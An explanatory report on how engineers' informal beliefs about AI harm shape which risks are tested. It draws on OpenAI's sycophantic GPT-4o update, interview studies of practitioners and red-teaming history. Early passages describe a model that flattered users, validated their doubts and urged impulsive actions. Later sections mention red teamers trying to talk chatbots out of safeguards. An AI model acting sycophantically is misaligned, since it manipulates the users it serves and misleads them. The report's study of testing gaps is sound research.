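# How engineers' folk theories of AI harm shape which risks get tested

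## What is a folk theory of AI harm, and how could it decide what is tested?

A folk theory of harm is an informal, mostly unchecked belief about how a technology hurts people, which guides what its holder looks for. Some engineers who build and test AI systems think of harm as bodily injury. Others assume that harm needs an attacker, or that it appears immediately. Developers can't test a system for everything before release, so someone has to choose which dangers to test for, often with little to go on besides a sense of how things usually go wrong. Folk theories may strongly affect that choice. It is an open question whether they do narrow testing, or whether commercial incentives and a lack of testing methods are the main limits.

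Suppose a team thinks of a chatbot's dangers as dangerous instructions, such as a recipe for a bomb or working malware. The team tests the chatbot with prompts that ask for such things, and it refuses them all. Meanwhile, a lonely user talks to the chatbot every evening and gradually stops calling friends. That user never asks for anything forbidden, so no prompt in the test set resembles those conversations.

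Something close to this happened at OpenAI in late April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety tests that could block a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". The company also checked answers to questions about suicide and health, but it had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

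OpenAI introduced a separate test for emotional reliance only that October, and ran it on the version of its next model, GPT-5, that ChatGPT had used since August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of replies that stayed within company policy. The August model scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and 0.782 on requests about violent crime. The updated October model scored 0.976 on emotional reliance. OpenAI built these tests from cases that its models handled badly, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary conversations went wrong. Still, the August model reached the public before anyone had its emotional reliance score. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

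OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of its release checks. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and some expert testers felt that the updated model was slightly off. OpenAI also wrote that it had expected a fairly subtle update, and that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. Those remarks sound like working beliefs about where harm comes from, but they could equally describe priorities or the pressure of a release schedule.

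### Where the term comes from

Cognitive psychologists such as Susan Gelman and Cristine Legare use "folk theory" or "intuitive theory" for the everyday causal accounts people use to explain things like why a ball falls or how an illness spreads. People form these accounts without formal teaching, and they leave a lot out. Training doesn't remove them, so an expert can hold a formal theory and a folk theory at the same time. *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* describes experiments in which expert biologists, under time pressure, fell back on the intuition that plants are not alive. Physical scientists in a similar position endorsed statements such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe.

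Arie Rip, a philosopher of science and technology at the University of Twente, applied the idea to technologists in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). For Rip, a folk theory is a generalisation that develops within a practice, serves the purposes of the people in it and guides their future actions. The blog post *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006) quotes him describing folk theories as expectations "based in some experience, but not necessarily systematically checked".

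Rip's main example was a story that nanotechnologists told about genetically modified crops. In this story, the public first welcomed the crops and then recoiled, and would do the same with nanotechnology unless scientists took care. The physicist Richard Jones, who summarised the paper in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, reports that Rip doubted both the history and its assumption that the public is fickle. Insiders even feared that a film of Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* would set off a major backlash, though surveys had found much less public fear than they assumed. The theory was based on a real event, experts believed it and, most important for testing, it gave them something to watch for.

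Researchers in human-computer interaction applied the term to users of opaque software. For *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, researchers interviewed 40 Facebook users and found ten folk theories of how the site chose the posts they saw. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) interviewed 28 young social media users for *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*. They use the term for intuitive, informal theories that people develop "to explain the outcomes, effects, or consequences of technological systems". Drawing on cognitive science, they describe these theories as often fragmentary and not very consistent. They distinguish folk theories from mental models, which are closer to a functional blueprint of a system.

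DeVito and colleagues observe that people keep a folk theory if it helps them reach a goal, whether or not it is correct. A Facebook user with a bad theory finds out fairly soon, when a post fails to reach the friends it was meant for. But an engineer may never find out that their theory of harm is bad, because the harm falls on somebody else, perhaps months later. If the engineer's goal is to get a model through its existing safety checks, a narrow theory might work very well.

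*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that "folk", a term for laypeople's guesses, can also fit professionals who know how the system works, because it describes the mode of explanation regardless of how sophisticated the speaker is. Researchers, too, hold informal accounts alongside technical ones. According to Lin, this happens when somebody makes a limited point about one feature of a system and others repeat it as an account of the whole.

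Developers often refine a finished language model by training it further on human preferences, which changes the same internal parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. One of Lin's examples is the common belief that this training adds a removable safety filter over a neutral core. Because the parameters are shared, Lin recommends checking for lost abilities and shifted values after each round of training. A developer who believes in the filter has less reason to run those checks. Lin also notes that existing catalogues of AI risk sort harms by type and severity but leave out the folk theories that shape how people reason about them.

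### Threat models and value judgements

A folk theory of harm comes before a threat model and usually stays unwritten. In a threat model, security engineers write down who might attack a system, what the attackers want and how they could get it, so colleagues can dispute and correct the document. An engineer who assumes that harm requires an attacker can write a careful threat model that leaves out users who become dependent on the system, and a reviewer who shares the assumption will not notice the omission.

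The line between a folk theory and a value judgement is harder to draw. Suppose two testers decline to test for emotional dependence. The first thinks chatbots don't cause it, because lonely people seek out chatbots and would have been lonely anyway. The second accepts that chatbots cause it but would rather spend the available month testing for risks from biological weapons, which could kill thousands. A good experiment might overturn the first tester's belief about cause and effect, but it would barely change the second tester's ranking of harms. Asking what evidence would change a person's mind is probably the best way to tell a folk theory from a value judgement.

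An employee who overlooks a harm may lack the relevant experience, rank the harm low, or both. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out that social media companies first relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful content. Some harms seemed obvious to these employees, but they missed others, including harms to women and to ethnic and sexual minorities. Gillespie and colleagues expect AI companies to repeat the pattern, but they argue from this history and present no new data on AI testers.

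### What a test can tell

In this report, harm is damage that has occurred to people, groups, property or institutions. Risk is the chance that a harm will occur and how severe it would be. An evaluation is any planned test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does to its users.

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system behave badly. The US military coined the term for soldiers who played the enemy in war games, where red stood for the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice, and AI developers took it from them.

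A harm taxonomy is a fixed list of harm categories that testers use to write tests or sort their results. Gillespie and colleagues report that AI red teams had to develop their own taxonomies while design teams were still wondering which harms to test for. Test sets also differ in what they count as harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares several widely used sets of test prompts. One of them, HarmBench, uses a standard list that includes violence, hate and self-harm. Another, AdvBench, treats as harm whatever violates the model's own safety constraints, so it leaves out anything those constraints don't cover.

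In 1993, the sociologist Trevor Pinch gave the classic account of what such tests can establish. Marres and Stark (2020), in *Put to the Test*, sum up the starting point as the idea that tests are to technology as experiments are to science. Engineers test a machine to learn how it will behave later, in other places and with other users. Pinch called this step from test to use projection. It is sound only if the test resembles real use in the relevant respects, and someone has to judge which respects are relevant.

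Marres and Stark discuss Donald MacKenzie's study of American intercontinental missiles. The military test-fired the missiles from California towards the Marshall Islands, but in a war with the Soviet Union they would have flown over the Arctic. Whether accuracy on the first route is evidence of accuracy on the second depends on what one believes about missiles, gravity and weather. MacKenzie concluded that any test result is open to challenge on such grounds. People mostly accept results anyway, because accredited practitioners share a convention about what an adequate test is.

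AI testing has an acute form of the same problem. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) cites a study in which language models scored almost perfectly on medical questions but became much less accurate when ordinary people used them. The test resembled real use in its medical content but not in who was asking. The mismatch is even larger for emotional dependence, which develops over many conversations, while a single-turn test consists of one prompt and one reply. Each reply may look kind and sensible on its own, so a tester who believes that harm is found in individual replies will think the single-turn test is close enough to real use. A folk theory of harm can thus supply the judgement of similarity that Pinch's projection needs.

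### From belief to release

A belief could shape a product's testing through five steps. These are the steps for the team that worries about dangerous instructions.

1. **Belief.** The team takes it for granted that a chatbot does harm by giving dangerous knowledge to people who ask for it.
2. **List of risks.** The team writes down weapons, malware and fraud. Nobody decides to leave out emotional dependence, because nobody proposes it.
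3. **Test material.** Testers write prompts for each item on the list, or borrow an existing set with similar categories.
4. **Scoring rule.** A person or a second AI model marks each reply as harmful or harmless. The team reports the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts that produce an output judged harmful. If a reply assures a lonely user that the chatbot will always be there, it counts as harmless.
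5. **Release decision.** Managers see a low attack success rate and approve the launch.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue for a version of the middle steps. They hold that testers construct harmfulness through their choices of prompts, categories and metrics, rather than discovering it ready-made, and that those choices affect which safeguards developers then build.

The sequence is a hypothesis, and real cases are messier because a risk can pass the first step and stall at a later one. In April 2025, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had no test for it in its release process. It did have tests for hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. OpenAI considered testers' unease about the GPT-4o update when deciding whether to release it, but gave more weight to favourable ratings from a trial with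 a small group of users. If a belief influenced that decision, it was about what counts as good evidence, and it took effect at the fifth step.

Some harms are also harder to score than others. It is fairly easy to see whether a chatbot has refused to explain how to make a bomb. But when OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, including conversations that showed emotional reliance, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. A team could firmly believe that emotional dependence is a harm and still hesitate to hold back a product because of a measure that experts dispute. Tests may also shape what engineers believe about harm. Engineers who spend years working with lists of forbidden requests might come to think of harm as a forbidden request.

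### What each kind of evidence can show

Interviews and surveys record what people say they believe. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design or use red-teaming data, and could ask them why they built their tests as they did. The answers are valuable, but people often explain their choices after the fact, and an engineer may cite a principle when the real reason was a deadline. Broad attitudes are even weaker evidence of which tests anyone ran. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found AI practitioners more optimistic about the technology than the general public, but an optimist might still test thoroughly.

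A gap analysis compares the risks that developers list or test with a wider list of risks, or with recorded harms. De Miguel Velazquez reports that 69 per cent of real-world AI harms in an earlier study of incidents arose in the interaction between people and AI systems, while fewer than 10 per cent of safety evaluations covered such interaction. (An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did.) The two figures come from separate studies with their own ways of counting, and incident records contain only what somebody noticed and reported, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Even an exact figure would not establish the cause, because one would expect such a gap whether engineers failed to think of interaction or thought of it constantly but had no affordable way to test it.

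A post-mortem is an account, by the developer or an outside body, of why an incident happened and what testing missed. It can establish that a particular test did not exist, as OpenAI's account did for sycophancy. But it is written with hindsight, and a company facing criticism or lawsuits has reasons to prefer some explanations. Admitting that it foresaw a problem and shipped anyway, for example, has very different legal consequences from saying that it did not foresee the problem.

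None of these sources alone can show that a belief caused a gap in testing. A stronger case would need a record of what the testers believed before they designed the tests, and a comparison where beliefs differed but budget, deadlines and legal duties were roughly the same. That comparison might be between two teams in one company, or between one team before and after it learned of a new kind of harm. In 2025, De Miguel Velazquez proposed to survey and interview practitioners about how their personal experience, their organisations and the media shape their view of interaction harms, and to examine part of how those views influence safety evaluations. The proposal had no results.

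## What do engineers count as harm, and why so often physical harm?

The clearest reports that engineers equate harm with bodily injury come from two interview studies that a Finnish research group published in 2019. Together they cover at most 14 people, and the interviews took place more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Later and larger studies fit the claim less well. Researchers have also found signs of other beliefs, such as that harm is a technical fault or that preventing it is the user's job, but the quality of this evidence varies a lot.

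### Two small studies from Finland

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI systems. Two were data scientists at a software company with more than 400 employees. The others were a development lead at a small healthcare firm, the chief technology officer of a small firm that serves process industries, a designer at a multinational consultancy, and an AI development lead at a large vehicle company.

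People understand the word "ethics" in different ways, so the interviewers mostly avoided it. They asked about practical matters, such as whether the company could trace a function or a decision back to the person behind it. In their analysis, they separated respondents' worries from respondents' actions, and treated a worry without any action as a lack of commitment. They used the word "ethics" in two direct questions. All six respondents agreed that considering ethics was useful to their organisation, but said that their development practices didn't take it into account.

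Five of the six worried that their systems might cause harm. But some respondents thought their own system couldn't harm anyone directly, for instance because it was purely digital business software. Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that developers see harm "primarily in terms of physical harm or harm towards humans" and ignore social, emotional and systemic effects. One of their examples of a systemic effect is that human drivers may behave differently, even irrationally, once many self-driving cars share the road, a change that is much harder to notice than a crash.

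This conclusion is imprecise, because "harm towards humans" could include humiliation or a lost job. Vakkuri and colleagues also quote none of the respondents in support of it, and they leave open whether developers are unaware of the wider effects or set them aside to get their work done.

The researchers also report that developers felt more responsible when a system could injure someone. Their main example is the healthcare lead, who felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users. The vehicle company's lead fits this pattern less well, because vehicles can kill people but the researchers identified no clear motive behind this respondent's efforts to limit harm. They did record a personal motive for one of the data scientists at the general software company. With only six respondents, one or two cases like these are enough to put the pattern in doubt.

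The healthcare lead also said that the team thought about ethics less because strict regulation already settled so much. So a developer who seems to have a narrow idea of harm may be assuming that a regulator has dealt with other harms.

The respondents placed the final responsibility on the user, such as a doctor or factory worker, whatever they had done to prevent harm themselves. Yet they saw little point in explaining the technical details to users. The chief technology officer said that paper-mill staff "don't really know what happens inside the system" and didn't need to. As Vakkuri and colleagues point out, developers were relying on people to judge a system's advice without understanding how it worked.

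The companion study, *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019), covers three healthcare projects and eight respondents. The projects were building prototypes of a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation, a speech recognition tool to help diagnose memory illness, and a tool for indoor navigation. According to the researchers, the developers thought that only physical harm was relevant and that none of their systems could cause it.

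A data analyst working on the marginalisation tool said it might affect how a region distributed its funds, or lead a school to take useless action, but "no one is going to die because of it". The remark sounds more like a ranking of harms than a mistaken belief about what the tool could do, since the analyst named two social effects before setting them aside. Evidence that the tool had misdirected money probably wouldn't change the analyst's mind, because the analyst already thought it might.

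After stressing the importance of storing data properly, a consultant on the same project added, "I personally can't see any way to harm anyone with the data we have". This is a belief about the world that a single case of harm could refute. Vakkuri and colleagues quote the analyst to illustrate a narrow view of responsibility, and the consultant to illustrate how seriously the teams took data security. Only the consultant's remark, however, clearly fits the definition of a folk theory.

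The companion study also found that developers could speculate about the social effects of their systems but had no means of addressing them. They had version control, documentation and established ways to catch programming errors, but no comparable procedure for working out what happens to a pupil whom the software wrongly labels as marginalised. No one required them to have one. The marginalisation team made sure it understood its algorithms because the project formally required it to. The other two teams had no such requirement and used third-party components without examining how they worked, although some developers recognised that transparency could matter.

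The two samples appear to be separate, since the companion study cites the earlier work as "a past case study" and the job titles differ, but neither paper states that no one took part in both. Even if the samples are separate, the studies are not independent. The same group ran both, with much the same questions and the same method of analysis, so any tendency the researchers had to interpret answers as "physical harm" would affect both. Vakkuri and colleagues also describe the companion sample as quite small for far-reaching conclusions.

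### What larger studies add

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. Most were interview studies, with 27 participants on average. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not see fairness, explainability or trustworthiness as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. The Finnish findings are typical of that period.

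Studies since 2023 describe practitioners who are much more aware of these issues. Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing different samples, though people who know a researcher will return to ask about ethics may think about it more than they otherwise would.

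In all four of the reviewed papers that compared how practitioners ranked different principles, privacy came first. This suggests that engineers don't generally equate harm with injury, since they would then be expected to rank physical safety first. The papers disagree about the other principles. Two found that practitioners gave fairness and transparency a high priority, while the other two found that practitioners ranked them below reliability and safety. One of the surveys, by Jakesch and colleagues in 2022, also questioned members of the American public, who were more inclined than practitioners to put safety first. The practitioners were more likely to choose fairness over performance.

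These results are evidence against the idea that engineers generally believe harm must be physical, but they don't rule it out. Someone who ticks "privacy" on a survey list may never have raised it unprompted in a planning meeting. Strong laws also protect privacy, in particular the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and many European practitioners told researchers that they had learned about the issue through these laws. Deng and colleagues define awareness as recognising that such concepts exist and matter to the organisation, which reveals little about how a person thinks harm happens. They also found more than 120 papers reporting that practitioners, including those whose job is responsible AI, often lack the expertise and training to do this work well.

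The evidence is also geographically limited, since only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. Several of those nine describe technically trained professionals as enthusiastic about progress and less concerned about its risks. In one comparison, American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners expected it to narrow income gaps between regions. The two groups disagreed about what big data would cause, so folk theories of harm may well differ from country to country.

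### Harm is immediate

The evidence that engineers believe harm must be visible immediately is thin. Most of it shows only that they respond to harm late, which could have many other causes.

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Eighteen recalled a case where their own work had unintended consequences after testing or release. They typically responded after something had happened, by fixing the system, issuing a disclaimer or moving to another topic.

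The participants gave reasons for this behavior other than a belief that all harm is immediate, though such a belief could also explain it. Some trusted their good intentions. One said that because the research aimed to reduce an existing problem, "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences". Others relied on university ethics boards, although these boards consider risks to the participants in a study, not to society at large. Many also said they had no guidelines for anticipating consequences and that academic careers reward rapid publication.

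Some participants in Do and colleagues' study saw their work as an early step towards a later technology. They expected that harm could take time, so misuse seemed too remote to worry about yet. This is closer to a belief that distant harm is somebody else's concern. The participants were also academics, who don't normally run release tests on commercial products.

*Bright and Dark Imagining*, a larger study by Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues, offers contrary evidence. The lead author interviewed 64 AI developers and five executives in 2018 and 2019, around the time of the Finnish research. Many of them had detailed pictures of the distant future. One developer worried about a harm that was neither physical nor immediate. She thought people could use her AI to run bots that found users who had just been through a break-up and sent them misogynistic videos.

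About half of the developers mostly imagined good futures and saw potential harms as distant, while about 30 per cent mostly imagined harmful futures. Hagtvedt and colleagues link this difference to the surprises developers had at work. Surprises during deep technical work, such as a program playing an unexpectedly clever chess move, tended to produce wonder and optimism. Surprises from looking at users or the wider social setting tended to produce darker thoughts, and these developers were more likely to build limits into the product. The more hopeful developers kept moral questions separate from design work and relied on general safeguards.

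If this is right, what engineers expect to go wrong depends partly on whom they meet, and those who never leave the technical work have fewer occasions to revise their folk theories. However, the account relies on people's memories of their own thinking. The interviewers also began asking more about the future after early participants brought it up, which would have drawn out more long-term worries than the Finnish questions about documentation and errors did.

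### Harm is a technical fault

On this view, a system does harm when it malfunctions, so fixing the malfunction removes the harm. There is fairly good evidence that engineers act on this view. In the first Finnish study, all six respondents worried about unpredictable behaviour and dealt with it through technical measures such as validating the model or removing features. In the companion study, developers felt accountable for programming errors and knew how to handle them. The analyst who had said that no one would die also said, "I aim to make error free software."

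Deng and colleagues describe similar habits in work on fairness. In a 2022 study, participants tried to make a model fair by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex. This seldom works, because a model can often infer sex from other details, and deleting the column makes it harder to check whether the model treats women and men differently. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examines model cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to describe its uses, limits and risks. The same habit may explain why these cards mostly name bias and model failure.

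A system can do harm while working exactly as its designers intended. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns et al., 2025) gives the example of Dora, an automated assistant that holds clinical consultations by telephone for Britain's National Health Service. A study of Dora found considerable benefits but also raised the concern that if Dora took all the straightforward cases, clinicians would see only the difficult ones and might burn out sooner. Debugging Dora wouldn't prevent this, and making it better at simple cases might make the problem worse.

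It is harder to show that engineers believe all harm is a fault, because people with good tools for finding bugs will find bugs whatever they think about harm. The developers in the companion study worried about social effects but had no tools for them, so their behaviour alone would give a misleading picture of their beliefs.

### Harm needs an attacker

OpenAI aimed its release tests for the sycophantic GPT-4o update mostly at malicious users, according to its own account, as if harm needed an attacker. Interviews are only weak evidence that individual engineers believe this. In the first Finnish study, four of the six respondents mentioned cyberattacks as one cause of unpredictable behaviour, but they said little about their own measures against them. Vakkuri and colleagues note that companies generally have established security policies and even whole security departments, so attackers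 may get attention because dealing with them is already part of someone's job.

Some of the academics Do and colleagues interviewed did reason from misuse. They thought their work was unlikely to be misused, so they saw little need to consider unintended consequences. One said that anyone who wanted to produce fake news at scale probably wouldn't have chosen that participant's model. This comes close to the belief in question, because it implies that there is no serious problem if there is no likely attacker.

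Other engineers underestimate attackers. One participant released a prototype expecting hardly anyone to try it, since research demonstrations usually attract little interest. But members of the public submitted more than a million adversarial examples, and the participant spent nights debugging the system and answering critics on Twitter. A developer who thought of harm mainly as the work of attackers would presumably have expected some of this.

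### Harm is the deployer's responsibility

Several research groups in different countries have found that developers assign other people much of the responsibility for harm. The evidence that developers hold this belief is therefore stronger than for the other beliefs, though what they say is more complicated than "blame the user".

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from private companies, the public sector and universities. The practitioners' work included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. As they saw it, powerful bodies decided what to build, users took over once the product was handed over, and AI systems went on changing beyond their makers' control. They accepted some responsibility, but described it as limited by these forces.

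A practitioner might hold the client responsible for commissioning a system, the user for misapplying it and the system for developing in unforeseen ways. Orr and Davis warn that an industry's habits of assigning responsibility can become "webs of deflection" in which every problem belongs to someone else. The Finnish respondents mostly held users responsible, while the Australian ones also named the organisations that set the terms of their work.

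The way companies assemble AI products encourages such divisions. A hospital's diagnostic software might combine one company's language model, another's speech recognition and a third's patient database. In 2023, Widder and Nafus reported on interviews with engineers about this kind of modular work. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), they found that people take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. Engineers can therefore test each component thoroughly without anyone testing the combined product.

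This belief is partly a moral and legal position. No experiment can settle whether a doctor ought to answer for a diagnosis, for example. But the belief also makes the factual assumption that the user can see the risk and do something about it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may be unable to. Suppliers may keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' components interact, and so appear only once the finished system is in use.

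A developer who leaves safety to the user is therefore often relying on the person with the least information. The assumption that users will catch errors can be tested, for example by giving doctors a diagnostic tool, planting some errors in its advice and counting how many they catch. An engineer who saw poor results and still held doctors responsible for the errors would no longer be mistaken about what doctors can do, but would be making a judgement about their duty.

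### Where the limit to physical harm comes from

Engineers may think of harm as physical partly because of system safety, the engineering discipline that identifies hazards in aircraft, power plants and similar systems and reduces them to an acceptable level. It spread through industries such as nuclear power and aviation between the 1950s and the 1980s. For most of its history, the discipline defined harm as physical damage to people and property, and later added damage to the environment.

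Fearnley and colleagues give four reasons why the definition of harm stayed narrow. Older systems followed fixed rules and had few connections to one another, which limited the kinds of harm they could do. A reactor, for example, could leak radiation but had no way to persuade people. Almost everyone agrees that injuries are bad, so regulators could act on them without taking a political side. Injuries are also fairly easy to observe and count, as a risk assessment requires. Finally, in everyday speech, being safe mostly means not getting hurt.

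Safety engineers paid attention to the mind mainly because a tired or distracted operator could cause an accident. For example, a pilot overloaded by a crowded cockpit display may react too slowly. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe a slightly wider tradition that also counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma, but they write that safety assessments gave priority to harms with "direct, immediate, and often physical manifestations". This statement is the most explicit support for the belief that harm is immediate, although it describes a professional convention rather than the views of individual AI engineers.

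Companies have strong reasons to follow the convention. The tradition's definition of safety underlies international standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars. A company can often use compliance as evidence that it has met its legal obligations. An engineer working to these standards looks for the harms they cover and may have no time or budget to look for others.

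It is less clear that AI developers got their ideas from this tradition. The two Finnish studies interviewed data scientists, software developers and managers, and only the vehicle company's lead obviously worked in an industry with a long history of system safety. Nobody asked the respondents where their idea of harm came from. Ordinary language could explain the analyst's remark just as well, since people with no training in safety engineering also feel that death is the most serious outcome.

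A safety engineer who considers only physical harm does so for a different reason than the consultant who couldn't see any way to harm anyone. The engineer may know that software can humiliate people or put them out of work, and still leave those harms out of a hazard assessment because another specialist is supposed to handle them. The engineer is following a written convention that colleagues can read and dispute, while the consultant holds an unchecked belief. Both could produce the same list of tests, but only the consultant would learn something new from a vivid example of non-physical harm.

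The convention has begun to change. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes hazards in safety assurance as sources of physical, environmental "or increasingly some psychological harm", and links this shift to the arrival of AI in safety-critical settings. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, and includes psychological and social harm as well as physical harm.

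### Should safety cover more than injury?

Fearnley and colleagues want system safety to include psychological harm but not systemic harm. By systemic harm they mean broad damage to communities and institutions, such as racial discrimination in access to healthcare or the erosion of democratic norms.

People who favour a wider definition of harm argue that AI products already do serious psychological damage. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested three chatbots with prompts that included terms such as "thinspiration", the chatbots promoted eating disorders in 23 per cent of their answers. In 2024, a mother sued Character.ai, alleging that one of its chatbots had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company denied the allegations. If they are true, psychological harm contributed to a death, and a safety assessment that left out the boy's state of mind would have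 missed a physical harm too.

Fearnley and colleagues also argue from precedent. After years of concern about social media, Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defined harm as "physical or psychological". The EU's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation likely to cause either. The field of system safety has also expanded before to cover environmental damage, with help from outside specialists. They think mental health professionals could play a similar part now, and that engineers could adapt existing hazard analysis methods.

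Their definition of psychological harm covers any emotional or mental suffering or distress, from passing frustration to a new mental illness. They accept that this sets a low bar for harm, but point out that a system is unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable. An assessor could well accept a high chance of mild annoyance but reject a small chance of severe depression.

Engineers exclude systemic harm partly because it is hard to measure. It develops slowly and indirectly, and it depends on politics, culture and the economy as well as on the software. An engineer can't tell from a model's answers how it will affect democracy in ten years. Without an estimate of a harm's likelihood and severity, an assessor can't say whether the risk is acceptable, and the basic method of system safety no longer works.

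Fearnley and colleagues also worry that "safety" would come to mean too much. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that a declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched the word to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made the point by imagining that the American agency that protects workers from physical harm also had to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. An inspector can order a factory to put a guard on a machine and check later that it has, but it would be much harder to say what a factory must do to comply with a duty to prevent every bad effect of its business.

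*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that people commonly define AI safety only or mainly in terms of catastrophic harm from future systems. It contrasts this with a broader conception that covers any harm AI systems cause. Researchers who use the narrower definition may care little about individual injuries, a traditional concern of system safety, so people who all say they work on "safety" may be looking for quite different kinds of harm.

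The demand for measurable harm is also a problem for the York group's proposal. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that current laws and regulations don't define psychological harm, which makes it very difficult to decide which risks cause it and what rules would reduce them. Measuring it is also uncertain, as the disagreements among OpenAI's clinicians showed. Ratings like theirs are probably good enough to compare two versions of a chatbot, but a company could easily contest a ban that depended on them. Psychological harm is easier to assess than damage to democracy, but much harder to assess than physical injuries such as broken bones.

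Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the widening of "safety" is good or bad overall, but they see a benefit for safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When everyone took safety to mean freedom from injury, developers had little need to say which harms they had considered. Now that the word can mean several things, they have more reason to do so, and a reader can see what they left out. The drawback they describe is conflict between groups in the field over what counts as safety.

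The argument for a narrow definition of safety is strongest when other people handle the remaining harms. Fearnley and colleagues assign systemic harm to "ethical AI", a wider field that also deals with social, political and economic damage. This division of labour could work in a company whose ethics staff have methods, a budget and the authority to delay a release, but the Finnish healthcare projects had no such staff. Even under the wider definition that Fearnley and colleagues propose, a safety assessor could pass the marginalisation tool without asking whether it sent money to the wrong schools.

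## How does a belief about harm turn into a red-teaming test?

A tester's beliefs about harm can shape a red-teaming test, but testers also borrow prompts, harm categories and scoring tools from one another, so someone with a broad idea of harm may still run a narrow test. The most detailed evidence of how this happens comes from Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who asked 22 people how they had made or chosen their red-teaming data.

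The researchers looked for participants on public websites where developers share datasets and code, and gave priority to people whose work others had downloaded or cited most. Of the 22 who agreed to an interview, 15 were PhD students, only three worked in industry, and one was still at high school. Before each interview, the researchers read the participant's papers and dataset descriptions so that they could ask about particular decisions, which made participants less likely to give an idealised account. The study is good evidence about public red-teaming datasets, most of which come at least partly from universities, but weaker evidence about the tests that large AI companies run in private before a release.

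### Why testers picture an attacker

Before anyone applied red teaming to chatbots, red teams in computer security broke into their own organisation's systems to find out whether an intruder could steal data or disable equipment. In that work, it makes sense to think of harm as something a malicious outsider does to the organisation, and the red team succeeds if it gets in.

When testers run the same exercise on a chatbot, the user takes the intruder's place. A red teamer might pretend to want a bomb recipe and try to talk the chatbot out of its safeguards. Nobody plays a user who is harmed by using the chatbot as intended, such as someone who gradually becomes dependent on it.

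Testers can be adversarial without imagining an enemy. Gillespie and colleagues mention the Catholic Church's Devil's Advocate, who from the thirteenth century questioned the case for making someone a saint by looking for flaws in the candidate. A red teamer could examine a chatbot the same way, looking for anything wrong with how it treats an ordinary user.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red teaming's military and security history led testers to see harm as "something imposed by hostile actors", and so to neglect harms such as a model reinforcing racial stereotypes. They base this on earlier research, not on their interviews. Some participants described more recent influences. One took up red teaming after seeing Reddit users post ChatGPT's detailed answers about robbery. Another had watched members of an online community discuss how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot. People who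 outwit a chatbot probably post about it more often than people who grow dependent on one, so an engineer who learns about harm from such forums will mostly read about attackers.

AI red teams look for much the same harms as social media moderators do. Gillespie and colleagues list graphic violence, hate speech, harassment, self-harm and misinformation among the shared categories. Moderators often judge one post at a time, and a tester who treats a chatbot's replies like posts will also judge them one at a time.

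OpenAI has said it starts red teaming with "an initial hypothesis of which areas may be the highest risk" and adjusts as it goes. The people it consults can affect that hypothesis. According to Gillespie and colleagues, OpenAI asked more than 50 experts to help test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms.

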